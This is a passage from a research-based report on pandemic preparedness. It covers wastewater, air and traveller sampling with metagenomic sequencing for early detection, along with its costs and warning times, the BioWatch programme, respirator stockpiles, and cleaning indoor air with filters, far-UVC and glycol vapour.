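Air sampling is the newest option. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the company Ginkgo Biosecurity and the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran air samplers in crowded areas of four American international airports from October 2023 to August 2024. O'Connor (2026) reports that PCR detected the COVID-19 virus in 98.3% of the air samples and influenza A in 17.2%. The influenza results tracked national clinical data (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match), swabs from travellers (0.73) and, less closely, aircraft wastewater (0.48). The COVID-19 results did not correlate significantly with any of these, perhaps because the virus was nearly always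 present and so the results varied little.

The airport team also sequenced samples after enriching them for chosen viruses, and found 30 viral species. That is a good result for air sampling, but all 30 species were already known. The study therefore supports adding air to the other kinds of sample, but it doesn't show how well air sampling would detect an unknown pathogen.

### Picking out a new pathogen

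In the laboratory, technicians concentrate the sample, break open the cells and viruses, extract the genetic material and convert RNA into DNA so the sequencer can read it. Software then discards low-quality and duplicate reads, removes human sequences to protect privacy, and sets aside reads that match organisms expected in the sample.

Millions of reads may still remain, and analysts can search them in several ways. They can look for relatives of known pathogens. They can look for reads that match a known virus for part of their length and then abruptly stop matching, which may mean that somebody has spliced in other material. They can also look for any sequence, known or unknown, that becomes steadily more common from sample to sample.

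Growth is the most general sign but takes time to recognise. If infections double every three days, a virus becomes five times as common from one weekly sample to the next. By the time a laboratory has collected 100 reads of it, about 80 will have come from the latest sample, 16 from the one before and three from the one before that, and three data points are weak evidence of a trend. Daily samples would give more points but require more trips to the sewage works.

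Many harmless sequences grow too. Those from winter viruses do so every year, and rain changes the mix of bacteria in a sewer. If software tracks ten million sequences and wrongly flags one in a million each week, analysts get ten false alarms a week. They need a record of at least one ordinary year to learn which kinds of growth to ignore.

A dangerous new strain of a common bacterium may be harder to detect than something entirely new, because its reads add to an already large background. *Versatile wastewater monitoring of pathogens and antimicrobial resistance* found that the gut bacterium *E. coli* made up about 1% of all reads in sewage, while the dangerous fungus *Candida auris* made up at most one in a million. Among a billion reads, an extra thousand from the fungus would at least double its usual count, but an extra thousand from *E. coli* would raise its count by only 0.01%, too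 little to notice.

Some evidence suggests that the method finds viruses nobody was looking for. *Untargeted longitudinal ultra deep metagenomic sequencing of wastewater* reports unexpected signals of influenza C and H5N1 bird flu, and its counts of the COVID-19 virus rose and fell with those from a PCR-based method. Both influenza viruses were already known, so software could identify them at once.

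AI should help most at this stage. A proposal by Simon Grimm, first author on the sewage study, published by the think tank IFP, describes how the analysis might work. A model trained on months of past data scans billions of reads a day and flags a few hundred. Another program predicts the shape of the protein that each flagged sequence encodes. An AI agent then investigates the flagged sequences, dismisses nearly all of them, and alerts a person when one protein resembles the molecule that influenza uses to enter cells, even though its genetic sequence matches nothing on record. None of this is far beyond what AI agents do in other fields, but the first model can't be trained without the months of past data.

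### How much warning an alarm gives

Suppose the number of people who have caught a new virus doubles every three days. To go from 0.1% of the population to half of it, that number must grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings, or 27 days. In general, if the alarm comes when a fraction *p* of people have caught the virus, and the doubling time is *d* days, the time left before half have caught it is

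*d* × log₂(0.5/*p*).

Detecting a pathogen once it has infected 1% of the population leaves about 17 days before it has infected half. Detecting it at 0.01% leaves about 37 days, so each tenfold improvement in sensitivity adds ten days. Real epidemics slow down before they reach half the population, which adds a few more days.

Delays use up this time. If a sample waits two days for a courier, sequencing takes two days, analysis one and confirmation two, and officials need three to decide what to do, the total delay is ten days. Infections grow tenfold in that time, which cancels the benefit of a system ten times as sensitive. A health agency may find it cheaper to cut five days from the delay than to pay for three times as many reads, which would gain about the same time.

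Doctors may also raise the alarm first. If a virus made many people gravely ill within days, US hospitals would notice well before it had infected 0.1% of the population, or about 340,000 people. Monitoring adds most when an infection is silent for weeks or looks like a cold. Such infections can also spread more slowly, which allows more warning. If infections double every 30 days, detection at 0.1% gives about nine months' warning. Snyder-Beattie's worst case is an airborne virus that stays silent for years, as HIV does. Hospitals would probably discover it only after most people had caught it.

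### How many reads it takes

To estimate how much sequencing a city would need, Grimm and colleagues compared how common 11 viruses were in the sewage data with public health estimates of how many people had each one at the time. For viruses that cause short infections, they calculated a conversion factor, which is the share of reads that come from a virus in a week when 1% of the population catches it. Their statistical model allowed the factor to differ between viruses, studies and sampling sites.

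The required amount of sequencing follows almost directly. Call the conversion factor *a*, and let a laboratory produce *n* reads a week. In a week when *i*% of people catch the virus, the laboratory can expect *n* × *a* × *i* reads from it. Adding up the weeks gives *n* × *a* × *c*, where *c* is the percentage of people who have caught it so far. If analysts need *K* reads in total to recognise the virus, the laboratory needs about

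*n* = *K*/(*a* × *c*)

reads a week. The speed of the epidemic drops out, because a slower one simply produces its reads over more weeks.

For the COVID-19 virus in sewage from southern California, *a* was about 6 in 100 million. With a threshold of 100 reads, detecting the virus by the time 1% of people have caught it takes 1.7 billion reads a week. Grimm and colleagues put the cost at $271,000 a year for one site, or about $3,000 per billion reads including sample preparation. Detection at 0.1%, or about 1,000 people in a city of a million, would take 17 billion reads a week. Larger orders cost less per read, so at the study's prices this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.7 million a year.

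The same calculation with other data gives very different answers. These are the yearly costs for one site at the same threshold:

| Source of sewage | Norovirus, at 1% | COVID-19 virus, at 1% | COVID-19 virus, at 0.01% | COVID-19 virus, at 0.01%, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | $52,200 | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | $86,800 | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
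| Ohio | $141,000 | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | Not tested |

Norovirus is cheap to find because it infects the gut and leaves the body in huge quantities. The differences between places are harder to explain. They may arise because sewers vary in how much rainwater they carry and how long sewage takes to arrive, or because teams prepared their samples differently. Either way, planners can't use a map to work out what a site will cost, so someone has to take samples there.

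Enrichment accounts for the last column. Technicians add molecular probes that stick to the genetic material of chosen viruses, then sequence mainly what the probes catch. This makes early detection affordable, but only for viruses that the probes fit. The effect on other viruses was unpredictable. One norovirus group became five times rarer in one study and 25 times more common in another. An agency that relied on enrichment to save money would lose some of the ability to detect unknown viruses that it wanted from metagenomic sequencing.

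The influenza results are the most worrying. The untargeted data contained no reads of influenza A, and even with enrichment the virus was found in only 13 of 266 samples from southern California. Few people there had influenza at the time, which partly explains this. Still, a new respiratory virus that behaved like influenza might spread widely before sewage testing detected it, which is a good reason to take nasal samples as well.

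The threshold of 100 reads is also an assumption. Ten reads might be enough for a virus that software already recognises, which would cut the required sequencing tenfold, while an unfamiliar virus might take 1,000. The costs include laboratory preparation and sequencing, but not the people who collect samples, write software and investigate alarms.

### Confirming a signal and acting on it

Biobot, a sewage-monitoring company, ran a large practical test during the 2026 football World Cup. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes the test from the point of view of the company, which sells this kind of monitoring. Working with laboratories at Baylor College of Medicine, Biobot sampled 14 sites serving about 14 million people for ten weeks and sequenced 579 samples. It used probes for more than 3,000 viruses, so the search was much wider than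 any set of PCR tests but still favoured viruses the probes were designed to find.

The programme identified 983 viral species, 133 of them relevant to human health. In Houston, the signal from the COVID-19 virus closely followed emergency department visits (a correlation of 0.88). Biobot found measles in some places with no reported cases. It found no Ebola, although a large outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Ebola result is only partly reassuring, because nobody knows how many infected visitors would have been needed to produce a signal.

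The most instructive finding was rubella at a single site. Its level stayed flat from week to week, whereas an outbreak would have grown or faded, and its sequence matched a strain used in vaccines or laboratory work. An online search showed that a facility connected to the same sewers makes rubella antibodies and viral proteins. Matus and Harrison concluded that the virus most likely came from the facility, but they could not confirm this because nobody had validated a PCR test for rubella in sewage. Confirming a known pathogen therefore depends on tests that laboratories prepare in advance. A new pathogen will have no such test, so laboratories need a well-practised way of making one quickly.

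Biobot took less than 12 hours on average to report a worrying detection to its partners. Health departments then asked how far to trust a weak signal, what a positive result meant and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus says she underestimated this layer of interpretation and communication the most. Officials and laboratories could have agreed on many of the answers before the tournament, though better sequencing would not have provided them. They could decide, for example, to resample a site within a day if two independent samples from it show the signal, and to call hospitals if the signal is growing at three sites.

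A detection system also needs staff to investigate its alerts. *CDC Cuts*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the CDC has lost nearly a third of its staff since January 2025, and that this has limited its response to measles and to the summer's foodborne outbreaks. If the agency struggles to respond to outbreaks it already knows about, it will be slow to investigate a sequence that may be a false alarm.

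### From an idea to a running system

SecureBio Detection's history gives a rough idea of the lead time. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* set out the concept in August 2021. The group says it began that year as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and later moved to SecureBio. Kaufman, the group's leader, recalls in a talk (*Transcript*, 2026) finding the idea of an early detection centre at the top of a list of projects by Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley, who was then running a vaccine start-up.

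The group published its first work on sensitivity in August 2023. Grimm and colleagues posted a full paper that December and a revised version in March 2025, and SecureBio Detection's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* later announced the paper's publication. By November 2026, Kaufman was describing a running system. Going from concept to operation took about five years, and the system is still a demonstration that starts with particular kinds of threat and does not provide national coverage.

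A second team would need less time, because it could copy the first team's methods and because sequencing has become much cheaper. Kaufman also warns that a tidy story leaves out how much depended on mistakes, personality conflicts and luck, so the work could have taken much more or much less than five years.

AI could speed up much of the work that filled those years. It can write the software, compare methods and search old data for signs that an earlier program missed, but it can't sign an agreement with a sewage works, persuade an airport to give up floor space or collect samples from a winter that has already passed. Suppose a country needs nine months to reach agreements and set up laboratory equipment, then a year to collect ordinary samples, and that programmers spend 12 months of that time writing the software. The system would take 21 months even if AI cut the programming to five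 weeks.

A laboratory should freeze part of every sample and keep all its raw sequencing reads. If a later model detects a virus that has been spreading unnoticed for two years, researchers can also use the archive to trace where it started. Freezers and hard disks cost little compared with sequencing, and a late analysis would still be useful against a pathogen that spreads silently for years.

### Plans for a national system in the United States

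The IFP proposal would spend up to $100 million a year to build a federal system over two to three years. It allocates $80 million of this to new sampling and sequencing at the CDC, in three parts:

- $44 million to collect nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports, detecting a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers have caught it
- $10 million to sequence aircraft wastewater at six airports, detecting a pathogen before 0.04% of travellers have caught it
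- $26 million to sequence samples from patients with respiratory illness whose PCR tests found nothing

The sensitivity figures come partly from simulations, and no system of this size has tested them. If they are right and infections double every three days, swabs would detect an outbreak about four days before wastewater sampling, for an extra $34 million a year. The two methods would not catch the same pathogens, and wastewater may be poor at revealing some respiratory viruses, so the extra money may buy more than the four days, which alone would look expensive.

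Data would come back within a day for swabs and two days for wastewater, and the CDC would publish it within another day so that companies and researchers could build their own detection software. Grimm compares this to weather forecasting, where the government pays for the radars and gives away the data. Unlike weather data, this data could help an attacker learn what the system misses. Publishing the reads but not the rules for raising an alarm would reduce this risk without removing it.

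The experts' median estimate for 2028 is a 0.3% yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic. At that rate, the plan's $100 million a year pays for itself if early detection saves at least $33 billion in such an epidemic. The proposal's estimate is hundreds of billions for a major outbreak. Even if that is several times too high, the plan would still pay for itself, and natural outbreaks strengthen the case. But early detection saves money only if the country can act on it, so part of the savings should be credited to spending on response supplies such as masks.

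The president's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included a similar system, a "Biothreat Radar" that, according to Think Global Health, aims to detect new pathogens within 24 hours. The same request proposed cutting $3.6 billion from the CDC. It remains unclear whether Congress funded the radar. In June 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) urged the government to restore funding for genomic surveillance to its 2020–2025 level of about $360 million a year, which suggests that funding had fallen. That sum had maintained around 1,500 sites covering about 45% of the population.

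Most of that work looks for known organisms. *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* notes that no US government programme uses metagenomic sequencing at scale, even though American companies dominate the market for sequencing machines. One reason is that the costs and performance of such systems are unclear. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* finds that this uncertainty holds back investment, and models three designs to help reduce it. One begins with patients' symptoms, one with signals from wearable devices and one with environmental samples, and all three then use sequencing to look for the cause. The uncertainty is a reason to start with a few sites in each part of the plan, because only running them will produce measurements to replace the simulations.

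### How BioWatch got stuck

The United States has built a detection network quickly before. In 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, the government launched BioWatch, which came to operate air samplers in more than 30 cities. The samplers draw air through filters, which workers usually collect once a day. Laboratories then test the filters by PCR for a short list of agents, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. The result can arrive as late as 36 hours after an agent is released.

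The hurry made sense at the time, but nobody had first measured how reliably the samplers would detect an attack in a real city. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security still lacked reliable information about this. In its first decade or so, BioWatch ran more than seven million tests and reported 149 detections, all from organisms that live naturally in the environment.

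The department tried to replace the filters with machines that would analyse the air on the spot. One estimate put the lifetime cost at $5.8 billion, and the department cancelled the project in 2014. A later replacement effort also ran into technical trouble. Department officials were still saying this September that new technology meant they had to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

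Deploying the network early had locked in a weak technology. The samplers, laboratory routines and agreements with cities all suited a daily filter and a short list of agents, so renewing the system each year was easier than redesigning it. Nobody could show that a new detector was better, because the old one's performance was unknown.

The next network could avoid much of this by buying sample collection and analysis separately. Agreements with sewage works and airports can run for ten years, because good sites stay useful. Contracts for sequencing and software should be short, since both improve quickly. The agency can also add harmless marker sequences to some samples without telling the laboratory, and publish how often the laboratory finds them, so that new methods can be compared with the current one.

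### Whether detection favours the defender

Snyder-Beattie argues that detection should favour the defender in the long run, provided somebody funds it. An AI that can redesign a pathogen to evade screening should also be able to do the screening, and checking an answer is generally easier than producing one.

The part of this argument about checking answers is less convincing than the rest. An attacker who has tested a design knows what it does, but a defender has fragments of it, mixed with billions of harmless ones, and must work out what the whole organism would do in a human body. The prediction tools that Feldman and Feldman tested made mistakes about well-known viruses even though they had complete proteins to work with. Later tools will do better, but checking is easy only where a quick test exists, and there is none for what an unfamiliar virus does to people.

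Growth in how often a genetic sequence appears is a better signal for defenders, because a pathogen can't cause a pandemic without copying itself, and the copies carry nearly the same sequence. An attacker may be able to disguise what a gene resembles, but can't prevent it from becoming more common as more people fall ill. Analysts can look for this growth without understanding the gene.

An attacker can still try to evade detection. A virus that leaves little trace in sewage would go unnoticed in a country that samples only sewage, and an outbreak released in many cities at once would be several doublings larger by the time of the first laboratory result. Mirror bacteria would be even harder to detect, because the enzymes used in ordinary sequencing cannot read mirror-image DNA. Finding them would require other instruments, such as mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight.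 A country can close these gaps if it pays to sample more places and more kinds of material.

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, think AI strengthens attack much faster than defence, because physical infrastructure does not improve at the pace of computing. Their view and Snyder-Beattie's may both be right, but for different years. Detection may be one of the first areas where the defender gains the advantage, because it needs less new infrastructure than most defences. The machines already exist, and travellers and sewage can be sampled every day. How soon the defender gains the advantage will depend mainly on how many sites are collecting samples, and a country that starts with none would need a year or two to catch up, however good its software.

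## Stocking respirators and making indoor air safe

When a laboratory finds a new pathogen in sewage, people still need a way to avoid breathing it in. Those who have to go out to work need a mask that fits, and everyone needs a place where they can breathe safely without one.

### The four-pillar plan

In October 2025 Snyder-Beattie published a plan with four "pillars": protective equipment, protected buildings, detection and medical countermeasures. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that it is basically a plan to buy time, in which masks and clean rooms would keep power stations, waterworks and hospitals running while laboratories develop a vaccine or drug. The first three pillars should work against any pathogen, but Snyder-Beattie leaves open whether medical countermeasures could.

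The plan has a target for each of the first three pillars, which Snyder-Beattie thought a concerted effort could reach by the end of 2027:

- Masks: most of the world's critical workers can get a reusable respirator within 24 hours. The American share would be 30 million respirators, for under $500 million.
- Buildings: a guidebook or AI assistant lets randomly chosen people convert a building within two weeks, using materials to hand, so that it keeps out all but a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth of the pathogens outside. The research would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.
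- Detection: monitoring reveals any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it, for under $100 million a year.

Snyder-Beattie put the total below $1 billion. That estimate depends on cheap masks, since it allows $500 million for 30 million American respirators, or less than $17 each. At $50, a common price today, those respirators alone would cost $1.5 billion. The budget also wouldn't cover essential workers worldwide. If there are about a billion of them, as the interviewer guessed, their masks would cost $10 billion even at $10 each.

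By late 2026, there was more visible progress in funding and organisations than in stockpiling masks. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May, said the funder expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity this year. It had already supported ProEquip, which is working towards a stockpile for American critical workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops masks and ways to clean indoor air. The target for buildings, a thousandfold reduction in particles, looks further off. In a quick test using only tape and towels, Snyder-Beattie's colleagues kept out all but about a thirtieth of the particles that are hardest to filter. That is encouraging for such simple materials but well short of the target, and nobody had yet validated instructions that an emergency manager could send to untrained households.

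### Disposable and reusable masks

An N95 is a disposable mask whose material catches at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to filter. An *elastomeric respirator* is a rubber or silicone mask that seals to the face and has replaceable filters. The *protection factor* of either is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means the mask keeps out 99% of particles.

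Leaks usually matter more than filters. If a filter lets through 0.03% of particles but 1% of the air slips in round the edge, the protection factor is about 97. If 5% slips in, it is about 20, and a better filter would hardly change that. At a meeting of hospital staff, manufacturers and officials, one presenter concluded that elastomeric respirators protect better than N95s because less air leaks round the sides (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024, *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection*).

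The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* argues for stockpiling them. The table combines the paper's prices and shelf lives with yearly costs from Walker and colleagues and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of protection.

| | Disposable N95 | Elastomeric half-mask |
|---|---|---|
| Protection factor | About 10 to 100 | About 100 to over 1,000 |
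| Price | About $1 | $20 to $40 |
| Cost per person for a pandemic year | $62.50 to $392.50 | $30 to $180 |
| Reuse | One shift, or a few at some loss of fit | Thousands of shifts, with new filters |
| Shelf life | About 5 years | 10 years for the facepiece, 5 for the filters |

Snyder-Beattie gives a longer shelf life of 20 years for one recent model made from a single piece of silicone, but says more tests would be good. A ministry should probably budget for a shelf life of ten years.

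In 2022 the US Strategic National Stockpile held about 540 million N95s. The country has roughly 50 million essential workers, so at one mask a day the stock would last

540 million ÷ 50 million = 10.8 days.

Six months' supply would take about 9 billion disposable masks. With reusable elastomeric respirators, each worker needs only one, so 40 million would be enough. At $50 each, they would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers can reach $10 each, which would reduce the total to $400 million. At a dollar per N95, even a $50 respirator pays for itself after 50 days of use. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a stock of elastomeric respirators fills 1.5% of the warehouse space that equivalent N95s would need.

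The number of masks required is uncertain, because estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to prevent the collapse of basic services run from 12 million to 45 million. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, whose work Walker and colleagues describe, recommended 58 million elastomerics, enough for 150 days with an allowance for loss and damage. It also advised that a tenth of government stocks be *powered air-purifying respirators*, in which a fan blows filtered air into a hood or mask. These suit people with beards or head coverings, but Snyder-Beattie puts their price at $600 to $2,500 each. If 4 million of the 40 million workers needed one, they would cost at least $2.4 billion, more than all the ordinary masks.

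### Why two masks can multiply

Suppose an infected person and a colleague both wear masks with a protection factor of 100. If the infected person's mask filters exhaled breath, one in 100 particles reaches the room. The colleague's mask lets in one in 100 of those, so the colleague inhales one in 10,000 of the particles they would have inhaled without masks. Snyder-Beattie thinks this would stop even measles, because a person can breathe out only a limited number of particles.

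The two masks' protection no longer multiplies if the first has an ordinary exhalation valve, which lets breath out with little filtering. The wearer is as well protected as before, but the colleague's total protection falls back towards 100. Many older elastomeric respirators have such valves. Newer models filter both inhaled and exhaled air, and a government buying for a pandemic should insist on them.

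Even then, 10,000 is close to a best case. A mask may leak differently when the wearer breathes out, because the pressure pushes it away from the face. US workplace rules also assign both N95s and elastomeric half-masks a protection factor of only 10, far lower than a successful fit test suggests, because masks often fit worse on the job than in a test. Two masks with a factor of 10 give a combined factor of 100. Snyder-Beattie says the silicone model fits 90% of faces at the first attempt without training, but among 40 million workers that would leave 4 million with a poor seal.

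Taking the mask off makes an even bigger difference. If a worker wears it for 95% of the time spent near infected people, the dose is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6% of the unmasked dose, and the effective protection factor is only 17. For two people who take their masks off independently, the combined factor is about 280. If they take them off together to eat lunch at the same table, it is about 20. An employer can therefore protect people more by giving them separate places to eat than by buying better filters.

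Trials of ordinary masks confirm that it matters whether people wear them. In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave people in hundreds of villages free masks and repeated encouragement to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. In the United States, Lewis Radonovich and colleagues randomly assigned outpatient health workers to wear either N95s or looser medical masks near patients with respiratory illness. Over four winters, 8.2% of the N95 group and 7.2% of the other group caught influenza in a season, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants spent most of each day without the assigned mask and could catch influenza at home, so the trial is weak evidence of how well elastomerics would work if worn throughout a shift in a deadly pandemic. But it is a good reason not to promise that issuing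 better masks will by itself reduce infections.

### Why masks ran out in 2020

On 3 March 2020 the US health department said its stockpile held about 1% of the masks health workers would need in a full-blown pandemic. Nicole McCullough of 3M, a large manufacturer of N95s, told a National Academies workshop that many organisations, in industry as well as health care, had not stockpiled. These organisations all tried to buy masks at once. Helena, an organisation that offered emergency finance for supplies, saw the price of an N95 rise from $1.20 to $12.

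3M made about 22 million N95s a month in the United States before the pandemic and about 35 million by March 2020, partly because it had kept idle machines for such an emergency. Although it was an experienced company with every reason to hurry, it took until the end of the year to reach about 95 million a month, a fourfold increase in roughly twelve months. Even that would have given 50 million essential workers fewer than two masks each per month.

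Machinery limited respirator production more than plastic did. The filter in an N95 is made of *meltblown* polypropylene. A machine forces molten plastic through rows of fine nozzles, and hot air draws it into fibres about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The maker then gives the sheet of fibres an electric charge so that it attracts particles. Polypropylene is cheap and plentiful, but the machines are large and precise, few companies built them, and a new one normally took around half a year to make and install. Manufacturers then had to tune the process and get the finished mask certified.

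China's daily output of all masks grew about twelvefold in February 2020, to 116 million, but fewer than 2 million of those were N95s. Some companies did overcome the machinery problem. The state oil company Sinopec built a meltblown plant in Beijing in 12 days, working with a machinery manufacturer and using its own polypropylene. Half a year was therefore not a fixed minimum, but few countries had an oil company and a machine maker that the government could put to work together so quickly.

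Transport caused a further delay. According to CIDRAP's *US program sped delivery of 1.2 billion personal protective equipment items*, the federal government paid for 437 cargo flights between March and June 2020, which cut shipping times from about 40 days to seven. An outbreak that doubles every three days would double 11 times in the 33 days saved. But faster shipping could not make up for the shortage in mask production. Only 5 million of the 1.2 billion items were N95s, enough for one essential worker in ten for a single day.

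The stockpile would face some of the same difficulties today. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reports that the great majority of the stockpile's respirators are disposable and foreign-made, and that expanding supplies of disposables in an emergency can take months. Elastomerics need good filters too, but a worker uses a few sets in a pandemic instead of hundreds of N95s, so a given quantity of filter material protects far more people. The facepiece is also easier to make. For the single-piece model, a factory injects liquid silicone into a heated mould, with no parts to assemble. AI might help improve the mould or find a cheaper silicone more quickly, but it would do little to shorten the time between ordering 40 million masks and having them on shelves.

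### How to compare ways of cleaning air

Infected people release pathogens into a room, and fresh air gradually carries them away. Engineers measure ventilation in *air changes per hour*, the volume of air supplied in an hour divided by the volume of the room. If ventilation supplies *v* air changes an hour, and a filter or lamp removes or kills pathogens as fast as another *k* air changes would, the concentration in a well-mixed room settles at a level lower by a factor of

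1 + *k*/*v*.

In a room with three air changes an hour, a filter that adds the equivalent of six more cuts the concentration of airborne pathogens to a third. Cutting it to a hundredth would take the equivalent of 297 more, which no ordinary fan could supply without creating a strong wind. Air cleaning therefore can't easily match a good mask, but it protects everyone in the room, including people who are eating. It does less for someone sitting face to face with an infected person, because the infected person's breath reaches them before it can be cleaned.

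### Ventilation and filters

Filters remove particles regardless of what the particles contain. HEPA filters, the densest common type, catch at least 99.97% of particles of 0.3 micrometres, about the size that is hardest to stop. Many building systems can't push air through HEPA filters and use coarser ones, which still help because the same air passes through them many times a day. A box fan with four of these coarser filters taped round it costs well under $100, and anyone can build one in an hour.

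The results in people are promising but uneven. In the Marche region of Italy, Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared COVID-19 infections in more than 10,000 school classes, around 300 of which had mechanical ventilation. The risk was at least 74% lower in the classrooms with the most fresh air. The study was not randomised, however, so the ventilated schools may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial in Australian care homes put HEPA filters in the rooms of about 135 residents. Those with working filters had fewer respiratory infections, but the difference in the main analysis could have been due to chance.

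One explanation is that people are exposed in more than one place. If a resident gets 40% of all exposure in the bedroom, perfectly cleaning the bedroom air can prevent at most that 40%.

### Ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material and proteins of microbes. Hospitals have used lamps that emit light at 254 nanometres for decades, usually aimed across the top of a room because that light irritates skin and eyes. In Peru, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air and 9.5% of those that breathed air from days when the lamps were on.

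During a measles epidemic in Philadelphia in 1941, William Wells and colleagues found that about 13% of susceptible children caught measles in classrooms with ultraviolet lamps, against more than 50% in classrooms without them. Later school trials, including a large one in Southall, west of London, found little benefit, probably because the children also met on buses and at home. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes for more than two years. Infections were 9% less frequent with the units on, but the difference was not statistically significant. A secondary analysis of the weekly counts found a significant reduction of about 12%.

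*Far-UVC* is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that hardly any gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye, but viruses and bacteria are small enough for it to pass through them. Lamps can therefore shine on a whole room with people in it. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) released a common bacterium into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Five far-UVC lamps cut the airborne level by 98.4%, giving *k* = 184. In 2024 a team at Columbia University reported that far-UVC cut the level of an infectious mouse virus by 99.8% in the air of a room where people were working. Both results are far better than a portable filter could achieve, but they measure microbes in air, and the school trials show how many things can stop cleaner air in one room from reducing illness.

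The safety evidence is good but short-term. Mice exposed for 66 weeks developed no skin cancers, and Japanese doctors who worked under the lamps for a year had no eye problems, though there were only six of them. The lamps also produce a little ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with household chemicals to form fine particles, so they work best in rooms with decent ventilation.

Official bodies disagree about how much exposure to allow. An American guideline permits 161 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours for the eyes and 479 for the skin, while the main international guideline permits about 23 for both. If a country allowed only a tenth of the light used in Eadie's chamber, and the rate of killing fell in proportion, the light would reduce bacteria about sevenfold instead of 62-fold. More long-term studies would settle the matter, and they should begin soon because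 measuring the effects of five years' exposure takes at least five years.

### Glycol vapour

Propylene glycol and triethylene glycol are the chemicals in theatrical fog. At much lower concentrations they form an invisible vapour, which condenses on airborne droplets, dries out the microbes inside and disrupts their membranes. The lungs are so wet that the same small amount has little effect on them.

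Snyder-Beattie says studies in the 1940s found reductions of up to about 10,000-fold in enclosed spaces, but he expects perhaps 30-fold in practice, because treated air keeps leaving the room. In the formula, the reduction factor is very large when there is almost no ventilation, because *v* is close to zero. With three air changes an hour, even a 30-fold reduction requires the vapour to work as fast as another 87 air changes an hour would.

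In an early trial in people, over three winters at a Philadelphia home for convalescent children, T. N. Harris and Joseph Stokes counted 13 respiratory infections in wards with glycol vapour and 132 in wards without it. Results among US Navy recruits were much weaker. These trials are 80 years old and their methods would not satisfy a regulator now, so they are worth repeating.

Snyder-Beattie describes the vapour as extremely safe but wants more research on long exposure. That caution is right, since studies of Broadway performers linked heavy exposure to stage fog with airway irritation. An office worker in constantly treated air would breathe a less concentrated vapour, but for many more hours.

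Triethylene glycol is attractive because the natural gas industry uses so much of it that the United States already makes enough to treat all its industrial floor space, and some homes, around the clock. Humidifiers or wet towels could spread it. But there is no plan for getting the chemical from gas companies to buildings, and no permission to use it. In January 2021, ten months after the pandemic was declared, the US Environmental Protection Agency gave two states emergency approval for a triethylene glycol product. Regulators could decide now, at almost no cost, what evidence they would accept.

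### Rooms that keep outdoor air out

Most respiratory diseases pass between people, so someone alone at home is safe from them without a respirator or air cleaning. A pathogen that persisted in soil and dust, as mirror bacteria might, would make outdoor air dangerous too. Hospitals already protect patients with weak immune systems by blowing filtered air into a room, so that air flows out through the cracks instead of in.

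Snyder-Beattie thinks many households could improvise this. About 60% of American houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, and people might be able to make the filter itself from fibreglass insulation, though so far this works only in theory. But a thousandfold reduction allows very little leakage. If just 1% of the incoming air bypasses the filter, the reduction can be at most a hundredfold. Householders would also need to check that the room works, and particle counters typically cost thousands of dollars. AI could help a great deal with designing a cheap sensor, but each test of whether untrained families can live in such a room for a week would still take a week.

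### Why buildings take longer than masks

Builders need to know how much clean air to provide. ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published one for infectious aerosols in 2023, after about half a year's work. It specifies 20 litres of clean air per second for each person in a classroom when infection is a concern. For 25 people in a room of 200 cubic metres, that is nine air changes an hour. Filtered and disinfected air count as well as fresh air, so schools can choose the cheapest mixture. The standard is voluntary until a government adopts it, which takes longer than writing it did.

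Far-UVC lamps would be harder to supply than filters and fans, which are ordinary goods, because the lamp industry is small. American commercial buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor, so they would need 450 million lamps if each served 20 square metres. Snyder-Beattie doubts that anyone could deploy far-UVC everywhere within two years, and Coefficient Giving places it outside its core priorities. That is sensible for a plan that ends in 2027, but it is a poor reason for governments to ignore far-UVC, because the industry will not grow by 2030 without orders.

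Installation takes longest. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a crew needs an average of two working days per building, it can finish 125 a year, and 5,000 crews would need more than nine years to finish them all. If the same crews started with 100,000 hospitals, care homes and control rooms, and spent ten days on each, they would finish those in 200 working days. Portable filters don't need a crew, so a government can buy those first.

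### Objections

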